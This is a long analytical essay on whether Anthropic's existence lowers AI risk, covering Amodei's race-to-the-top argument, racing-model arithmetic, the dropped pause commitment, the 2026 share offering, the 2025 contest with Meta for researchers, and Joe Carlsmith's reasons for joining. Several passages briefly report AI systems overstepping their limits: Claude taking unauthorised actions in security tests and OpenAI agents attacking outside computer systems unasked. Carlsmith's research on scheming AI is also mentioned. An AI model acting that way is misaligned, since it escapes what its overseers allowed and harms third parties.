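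That concession is consistent with the bet, since someone may reasonably join a badly run relief effort if it's the only one. But it makes the bet depend heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. If the careful course would be for everyone to slow down, a company that helps others slow down may do more good than one that keeps up with them. Anthropic claims to do both, and has to show that keeping up doesn't undo its work to help others slow down.

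### The benefits, and the authoritarian rival

Amodei also argues in his essays that the benefits of AI are too great to forgo. He makes this case most fully in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he estimates that AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts it could manage a century's progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. He thinks that within that decade medicine could eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident that AI will end poverty, and sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace unless people make it do so.

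About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if Amodei is even roughly right, each year of delay means a terrible number of deaths that could have been prevented. But Amodei also writes that market forces make many of the benefits look inevitable unless the risks derail everything, while the risks depend on what people do. In that case, most of the cures would arrive without Anthropic. The benefits are a reason to oppose a permanent worldwide halt, but they do little to explain why the world needs Anthropic.

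The other argument concerns authoritarian states, above all China. Amodei first presented it as an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and AI could also make dictatorship far harder to overthrow. He says authoritarian governments would keep developing AI if American companies stopped.

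This is a serious objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker reason for founding Anthropic, since OpenAI and Google were already American and ahead. Another American company might lengthen the country's lead, but that lead also depends on security, because a government that can't train a frontier model may still be able to steal one.

The argument also depends on how long the lead is and whether China would accept limits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly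 only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause, but he has moved some way towards negotiation. His September plan includes seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping the restrictions on chip exports, and in November he welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on training, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something.

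### The race to the top

Amodei responds to the worry about competition by arguing that Anthropic can use it to create a "race to the top". His November 2026 essay describes several ways one company's good conduct could spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Publishing detailed analyses of the risks can help the public oversee the whole industry. A reputation for a responsible practice attracts talented people whom the company's rivals also want. Amodei explicitly denies that "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

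Amodei's best example is hiring. When a candidate accepts an offer because of some practice, he asks that person to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Researchers are scarce, and a company may prefer adopting a popular policy to losing recruits. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works quietly.

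This is plausible, and people who have competed for staff will recognise it. But the pressure should work best for practices that are visible and easy to copy, such as publishing a policy. It should work less well for slowing down, because a company that follows suit may fall behind its competitors. The evidence is mostly Amodei's word, since he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring story but cautions that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care.

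Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but that its record still supports the strategy. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, draws on those admissions to argue that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race towards it, as well as towards better safety, and that Anthropic could encourage better safety from second place. He also thinks the standard Anthropic calls the top is far too low, so the world would still be in danger even if Anthropic fully succeeded in spreading it.

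### When a careful entrant lowers the risk

Amodei claims that if Anthropic operated as it hoped to, the overall risk from AI would be lower than if the company didn't exist. The figures below work through that comparison, but they are only illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that without the company the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The company's own AI would carry a risk of 10%, and it has a 25% chance of building the decisive system first. If a rival builds first, the rival's risk applies. Let x be the number of percentage points that the company's presence adds to its rivals' risk. The total is then

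0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (20 + x).

| Effect of the company on its rivals | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17.5% |
| Competition adds 5 points | 25% | 21.25% |
| Good example removes 5 points | 15% | 13.75% |

The company breaks even when x is about 3.3. The margin is small, even though the company is twice as safe as its rivals, because a rival builds first three times out of four. In general, if the company builds first with probability w, and its own risk is d points lower than its rivals' was, it breaks even at x = w × d / (1 − w). With a 10% chance of building first, it could add only 1.1 points to its rivals' risk before doing harm on balance. With a 50% chance, it could add 10. This gives a careful company a reason to want the lead, but it will probably put more pressure on its rivals as it catches up with them, so w and x are likely to rise together.

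The margin also shrinks if competition makes the careful company less careful. If its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, it breaks even at 1.7 points.

The calculation assumes that only the first system matters. If several companies reach the same level within months of each other, each of their systems may be dangerous. If one system has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and another has an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%. Adding a careful developer can then only raise the total risk, unless it makes the others safer. Amodei's best reply is that well-built AI would be among the strongest defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Whether that is true depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which may differ between, for example, computer security and biological weapons.

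### What the racing model adds

The illustration assumes a value for x. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model of where that value might come from. In the model, n teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

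Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. By cutting safety a little, a team gains a better chance of winning, which is worth more to it the greater the enmity. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These balance when every team chooses

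s = μ / (n × e),

or full safety if that figure is above 1. For example, let μ be 2 and e be 0.5. Four teams can race in complete safety, but a fifth brings a 20% chance of disaster, and a sixth raises it to 33%. If enmity falls to 0.4, five teams are safe again.

In another version, every team knows everyone's skill. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1, so it takes less care when a rival is close behind. Adding teams tends to narrow this lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. AI companies test their models on the same public benchmarks and release them within weeks of each other, so this version is probably closer to the real industry.

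All the teams in the model care equally about avoiding disaster, so it can't show what effect an unusually careful entrant would have. It shows only the harm that one more competitor may cause, which depends heavily on how the competitors feel about each other. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument, because its founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. If the race to the top both spreads good practice and builds trust between companies, it could offset some of that harm. The model also implies that a new entrant may do no harm when there are few teams and taking risks brings little advantage.

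### What rivals copied

Rivals have followed Anthropic most clearly in adopting one type of safety policy. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models reached set levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. The order of publication fits Amodei's account, and a working example must have made it easier for the others to write their own.

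But there were other causes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea and promoted it to the industry. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework appeared just before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to have such a framework. Some version of these policies would probably have existed without Anthropic, perhaps later and in a weaker form. Companies with similar policies may also behave differently in practice.

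Embedded evaluators are a newer test of the claim. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. By the end of November the work had begun, and he reported that a White House accord on superintelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. If other companies now admit evaluators before the law requires it, that will be good evidence for the race to the top. If they wait for a law, Anthropic may still deserve some credit for showing legislators that the arrangement works.

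Anthropic is not always the first to adopt a good practice. In the summer of 2026 it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude took unauthorised actions during security tests. It was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Each company was responding to its own incidents, so one may not have copied the other. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) noted that both were pausing or slowing some of their work and that "neither is stopping".

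### The dropped promise and the delayed model

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

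Amodei has since given a further reason for avoiding rigid commitments. He argues that a company that writes a fixed list of requirements for future models may devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. That is a good argument for revising the list, but it doesn't explain why a company should give up the promise to stop when its safeguards, whatever they are, are not good enough. The argument about less careful rivals does explain it, but it also weakens the case for Anthropic, which rests partly on a prediction that the company would hold back when others would not. Anthropic withdrew its most definite commitment to hold back because others would not do the same, and if rivals learn from its example, they can also learn to drop their own commitments.

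Within months Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. He argued for this in his September essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed starting with the embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. The final step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

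The November essay turns the middle step into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block any release or internal training that posed an unacceptable danger to the public. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. This goes far beyond what Amodei wanted in January, when he recommended limited rules while people looked for evidence to support stronger ones. He says his theory of how Anthropic does good has not changed, but his call for government powers to block competitors' models implies that he doesn't expect a good example to be enough.

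Anthropic has started to apply parts of the outline to itself. It delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a model that advances the frontier in research on improving that model's successors.

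Lifland and his colleagues tried to estimate how much difference this makes. In their model, the delayed training run sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress isn't lost. They view the waiting period more favorably. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

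Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose substantial business from a six-week delay that barely slows the arrival of dangerous AI. The delay could also reduce risk without slowing anything, if the extra work on security and alignment succeeds. Anthropic has shown that it will hold back on its own when its leaders choose to, but because it dropped its earlier promise, outsiders no longer have a commitment that specifies when it must.

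### The share offering and the statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record $81 billion offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan). Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose important risks and may be sued if they omit one, so the warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. But it shows that Anthropic told investors much the same thing as it tells the public.

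The warning may also give the directors some protection if caution lowers profits, since shareholders bought knowing this could happen. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is responsible for holding it to its mission. Neither the corporate status nor the trust removes the pressure that comes with a share price. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

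The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

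Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record in Nolan's article about its break with much of the AI safety community. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get companies to compete on safety. It remained true, the spokesperson said, to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". This reply restates the race to the top argument without answering either of the specific complaints. Amodei comes closer to answering the complaint about self-improving AI in his November essay, where he writes that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement, and proposes the waiting period as a safeguard. His critics want a ban, and more than 100 of them demanded one outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the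 day the shares began trading.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone could believe this and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Suppose again that the company's AI carries a 10% risk and its rivals' AI carries 20%, but that the company now has a 70% chance of building first. Anthropic then accounts for 7 percentage points of the total risk, and all its rivals together account for 6.

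## The 2025 contest for researchers and the weight of mission against pay

Amodei's hiring story depends on researchers caring about how an employer behaves as well as what it pays. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some researchers so much money to join that their decisions became a rough test of whether they do.

### Meta's offers and the replies

In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. News reports in June described signing bonuses of $100 million for people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Quartz reported that Meta recruited four senior OpenAI researchers in about a week. At least seven OpenAI employees had accepted offers by early August, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025).

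The exact terms are less clear. Storyboard18's *Why Anthropic's AI talent rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Rs 862 crore offers* describes the $100 million as pay over four years, or $25 million a year, rather than an upfront payment. According to CryptoRank, Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann was "pretty sure" the figure was real.

Altman replied in a memo to OpenAI's researchers, and it soon leaked. Futurism's *Leaky Ship* quotes him as writing that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta had missed its top targets and "had to go quite far down their list". He added that OpenAI was reviewing pay across the research organisation, and that he saw "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock", according to TheFly. Altman evidently didn't want to rely on the mission alone, though a careful manager might say the same things to researchers who would have stayed anyway.

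Amodei said on a podcast that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Anthropic assigns each new employee a level and does not negotiate pay, and Amodei refused to make exceptions for people with offers from Meta. He thought it unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He also thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission, and that money could not buy it.

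If Anthropic's staff had cared mainly about pay, Amodei could have lost many of them under this policy, so his confidence is some evidence about their motives. But he did not say how many had received offers or how large the offers were. Anyone who refused to talk to Zuckerberg never learned how much they were turning down. Mann also credited the mission, but acknowledged that people in "different life circumstances" might reasonably accept such offers.

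### Zuckerberg's letter

Meta also had a mission to offer. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have their own to help them pursue what they value. By contrast, he said, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on "a dole of its output". He expected the choice between these two approaches to be settled by the end of the decade.

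Zuckerberg's argument has much the same structure as Altman's in 2015 and Amodei's later, but the danger he describes is that people will lose their independence and their work. In his two sentences on safety, he expects "novel safety concerns" and promises to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models Meta releases openly. He doesn't mention extinction or AI that escapes human control.

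A researcher who accepted Meta's pay may also have believed in its mission or wanted the computing power that Zuckerberg advertised, so Altman's division of researchers into missionaries and mercenaries is hard to apply. Meta's recruiting also shows that a developer can appeal to large stakes while saying very little about catastrophe.

### What the retention figures measure

Press coverage of Amodei's remarks cited figures that SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, had published in May. Of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% stayed for two years. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

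SignalFire took these figures from LinkedIn profiles, which may be wrong or out of date. The analysis covers 2023 and 2024, before Zuckerberg made Meta's offers, so it can't show how anyone responded to them. The Meta figure covers the whole company, including people who didn't work on AI.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan reports, so this group was the most likely to be there for the mission. The rate is therefore weak evidence about retention among the thousands who have joined since. DeepMind, which Google had owned for about a decade by then, had a retention rate almost as high.

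The ratios may partly reflect the companies' sizes. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, four would leave OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way. That could explain only part of an eight-to-one ratio. SignalFire suggests that Anthropic also attracted engineers because it was the fashionable start-up, gave researchers a lot of autonomy, and made a model that engineers liked using.

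Later figures do not show an advantage for the companies with the most ambitious missions. In August 2025, SignalFire ranked Meta first among the big technology companies at hiring and keeping engineers, with two joining for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI were growing faster, but were still too small and young for a fair comparison of retention. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gave no retention rates for individual AI developers, but found that their mix of staff had come to resemble that of big technology companies, with large sales, marketing and support departments. The argument for joining a company to influence a dangerous technology was aimed at researchers, and it applies less obviously to staff in those departments.

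### A model of motivated workers

Economists have studied people who care about their employer's purpose, mostly in schools, hospitals and charities. The best-known model comes from Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, published in 2005. A worker carries out a project that either succeeds or fails. Her effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. Her employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage, w, plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the mission also gets a private benefit from success, θ, which is zero for anyone who works only for money. She chooses

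e = b + θ.

Motivation and the bonus are perfect substitutes here, so the employer can pay a motivated worker less. How much less depends on what she could get elsewhere. If her other options are poor, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between the value it places on success and θ, or zero if she cares more than it does. If her other options are good, the bonus has to be

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ,

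where u is the value to her of the best alternative. The square root is the bonus that somebody with no interest in the mission would demand, so she gets the market rate minus a discount for caring.

For example, let success be worth 0.6 to the employer, θ be 0.2 and the fixed wage be zero. With no good alternative, a motivated worker gets a bonus of 0.2, against 0.3 for an unmotivated one. If a rival's offer then raises u to 0.125, her bonus rises to 0.3 and the unmotivated worker's to 0.5. Her employer has to raise her bonus by half even though she cares exactly as much as before. A frontier developer can therefore pay well and still have a devoted staff. Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The evidence of motivation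 would be how much more those engineers could have earned elsewhere.

Besley and Ghatak also show that workers and employers who share a mission should end up together, which supports Amodei's point that Meta's method would attract a different kind of person. They warn of "mission drift", in which an employer hires people for one purpose and later changes it, and they suggest using trustees to guard against this. An employer that depends on motivated staff has a commercial reason to keep its mission, or at least to appear to keep it.

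In the model, employers can see how motivated each worker is, but in practice they have to ask. Anthropic has asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. But candidates can easily guess which answer Anthropic wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy about the stock going to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Someone can dislike losing a fortune and still think the company should stop, so the question may favour people who are good at sounding indifferent to money.

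### Do people accept less from an employer that does good?

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this with real jobs whose applicants did not know they were in an experiment. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Some workers, chosen at random, read about the company's gifts to charity. All the workers then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for one minute of interpreting images. Burbano drew the payment at random and gave the task only to those willing to do it for that amount, so workers who overstated their minimum could lose the task but could not raise their pay.

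Among the 434 workers she kept in the analysis, those who had read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average and the others for 15.8. The difference, about 12%, was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than others, but reading about the charity reduced that gap by about 6 cents. However, only about two dozen people in the comparison group had perfect ratings, which makes this result less reliable. In a second experiment, on a site where freelancers bid for jobs typically worth hundreds of dollars, people who had learned of the employer's good works bid 44% less.

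These percentages are a poor guide to how a researcher would respond to an offer of $25 million a year. Burbano's workers were choosing a brief job from a stranger, and the good works were donations, whereas AI researchers would be working on the mission itself. A person who already has several million dollars can also turn down many more without much change to daily life, so refusing a large offer may reflect only a mild preference.

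Burbano's explanation also makes it harder to infer that people have ideals because they accept low pay. Her survey suggested that workers took the charity as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which even a completely selfish person would value. Some of Anthropic's staff may likewise have stayed because they trusted Amodei to treat them well, and his refusal to give a few people huge raises may have added to that trust.

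### Shares that were rising fast

The people who turned Meta down also had a financial reason to stay where they were. Employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned but lose those they would have earned by staying. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and by the end of July 2025 it was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, according to Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*.

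Suppose an employee refused $100 million from Meta, and by leaving would have lost shares worth $5 million at the lower valuation. Leaving salaries aside, she must have valued her other reasons for staying at no less than $100 million minus what she expected the shares to be worth. The table does not account for tax or the new shares a company issues as it grows.

| Valuation she expected | Her shares | Least her other reasons were worth |
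|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion | $5 million | $95 million |
| $170 billion | $14 million | $86 million |
| $350 billion | $28 million | $72 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $122 million | Nothing |

Investors bought shares at the third of these valuations in early 2026 and at the last in Anthropic's public offering that November. Few people in July 2025 can have counted on such a rise, and Meta's offer was much safer than shares in a private company, so refusing it was a sacrifice for someone with modest expectations. But the people most likely to expect the rise were those who believed that AI was about to transform the world. That belief is the first premise of the argument for building AI and also a good reason to hold shares in an AI company, so a researcher acting on either the mission or the investment would have stayed.

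The same difficulty affects Anthropic's share sale of 2026. In February the company arranged for current and former employees with at least a year's service to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $350 billion. The sale was planned at $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Employees sold less than the buyers wanted, which Shopifreaks' *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (2026) attributes to optimism about the coming public offering. By November the company's valuation had more than quadrupled. Keeping the shares may have expressed faith in the company, but it also left people with more to lose if Anthropic ever stopped. Joe Carlsmith took precautions against this conflict of interest when he joined.

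### The giving pledges

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. He seems to have been interested in giving before he became wealthy. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls sharing a car with him when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities do the most good.

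At the offering price, the founders' pledge came to $112 billion, which would leave them $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. Fortune reported that *Forbes* had estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion in January. The founders could therefore keep the pledge in full and still be slightly richer than when they made it. Anthropic's filing for the offering describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

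If the founders do give the money away, that will be strong evidence that they did not build Anthropic mainly to live in luxury. They would still have a financial interest in the company's growth, because a higher share price means more money for the causes they care about. This effect can be stronger for employees, because the company matches their gifts by up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At the full rate, a $5 million gift of shares becomes $20 million for charity. A generous employee could have turned down Meta for that reason without thinking that Anthropic makes AI any safer.

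### When money and mission conflict

In 2025 an employee who stayed at Anthropic kept both the mission and the shares. The interview question describes a harder choice, in which the company stops for the sake of safety and the shares become worthless. Refusing Meta's offer is weak evidence of what an employee would do in that case, because they might lose a fortune, get nothing comparable in return, and sincerely come to believe that stopping was unnecessary. This affects whether Anthropic would build AI better than its rivals, since leaders who wanted to stop would need their staff to go along with it.

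Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. After that, their gifts will be better evidence than their pledges, because a donor can't take a gift back. Even so, what people do with their money is an imperfect guide to why they took the job, since someone could join Anthropic for the pay and give most of it away, or join to prevent a catastrophe and keep all their shares.

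## Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In a long post published on 3 November 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic and what worried him about the company. Outsiders usually have to guess why someone joined a frontier developer from what that person does with job offers and shares. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how much was at stake in advanced AI, and had written reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against the people training them.

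Carlsmith's post is mostly about the fifth premise, that his joining would make a difference. He concedes more to Anthropic's critics than the company's leaders do, so his case for joining depends heavily on what he would do there.

### The work he wanted to do

Anthropic hired Carlsmith to help write Claude's constitution. He thought that designing the character of an AI that might eventually exceed human abilities was an unprecedented technical and philosophical challenge, and that his background suited him to it unusually well. He also wanted to learn from the people most likely to put ideas about alignment into practice. He had written about the subject from a distance, and he expected that working beside them would show him what he was missing. Other recruits give the same reason. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a frontier company's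 safety team, lists being "close to the action" first among the reasons in favour.

Carlsmith gave some weight to a good argument that the constitution matters little for the worst risks. Telling an AI not to take over the world is easy, but building one that reliably obeys any instruction is hard. If most of the danger comes from disobedient systems, better instructions won't remove it. He replied that an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were subtly wrong, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. He also expected the document's content to affect how well training could instil it, and to matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

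Those replies show that the work has some value, but the fifth premise depends on how that work compares with what else he could have done. He said much of his uncertainty was about that comparison, and he chose not to explain his thinking publicly. He therefore claimed only that Anthropic might be the best place for him, and that this was plausible enough to be worth trying.

### The objections he considered

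The most basic objection is that Anthropic makes the world worse and that people shouldn't work for organisations that do. Carlsmith thought the company was probably net positive because a frontier developer can do some useful things that others can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the evidence. He also felt worse about the industry when he pictured it without Anthropic. In his notes, he cautioned that this comparison has to account for what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and said he was wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

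His decision did not depend on the answer. He wrote that an employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to do harm. But an employee's particular work can outweigh this harm, and he named two alignment researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, whose work there seemed good to him.

Others argue that the priority is what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means slowing or halting frontier development, preferably through an enforceable agreement. Since the companies have reasons to resist this, its supporters might be more effective outside them. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought somebody would still have to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. He also thought people inside a company could promote restraint by getting the company to share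 evidence of danger and support regulation.

Carlsmith had the least to say in his defence about the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic. If too many of them work at one company, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and other organisations lose people they need more. He accepted that this was a real drawback and that he was adding to it.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith spent some time considering what he could still say. He agreed to get the company's approval for writing specifically about his work there, and he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. The approval requirement therefore covers Claude's constitution, the subject on which he now has the most to tell. He has continued to argue for measures that would constrain his employer, though these arguments can't show what he has decided not to write.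 In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he proposed that a company whose failure could kill everyone should have to satisfy a neutral third party before going ahead, under rules at least as demanding as those for nuclear power. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) also lists him as a signatory of a July 2026 letter by employees of frontier companies on pacing AI development.

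A company can also change what its employees believe. Carlsmith had already published many of his core views, which makes later changes easier to notice. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him. He would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might persuade him with good arguments.

Carlsmith's pay was a harder issue. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his shares lose their value. A reader on LessWrong asked why he would accept shares at all, since his assessment of Claude might one day lead him to advise the company to stop. Carlsmith answered that he could give much of the money away, but that he also cared about security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children. He would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. His answer was candid, but it left the conflict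 of interest in place. He mentioned one remedy, which was to pay safety staff the same total in cash so that they would not be poorer than their colleagues.

Finally, joining Anthropic may signal more approval than Carlsmith feels, which is partly why he wrote the post. He preferred Anthropic's attitude toward safety over that of some competitors, but he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there and would probably have pushed harder for regulation. He also criticised the company for having once used secret agreements that stopped former employees from disparaging it. Many people will hear only that a well-known writer on AI risk joined Anthropic, and the post does little to change what they infer from that.

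### Whether his beliefs fit together

Near the end of the post, Carlsmith set out four beliefs that would lead many people to turn the job down:

- The technology has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and Anthropic itself could play an important part in that.
- Neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.
- AI's medical, economic and other direct benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence.
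- The only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

On the second point he was also criticising his own work. He had spent much of the previous year on the most promising plan he could find, which he summarised as getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling superintelligence turns out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise people would have to rely on AI systems to make those advances under commercial pressure, even though they barely understood the systems and the systems might be working against them. Thinking the plan through had made him more pessimistic.

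One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found it incredible that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and yet reaches the opposite conclusion. The commenter thought he should lobby for an international treaty instead.

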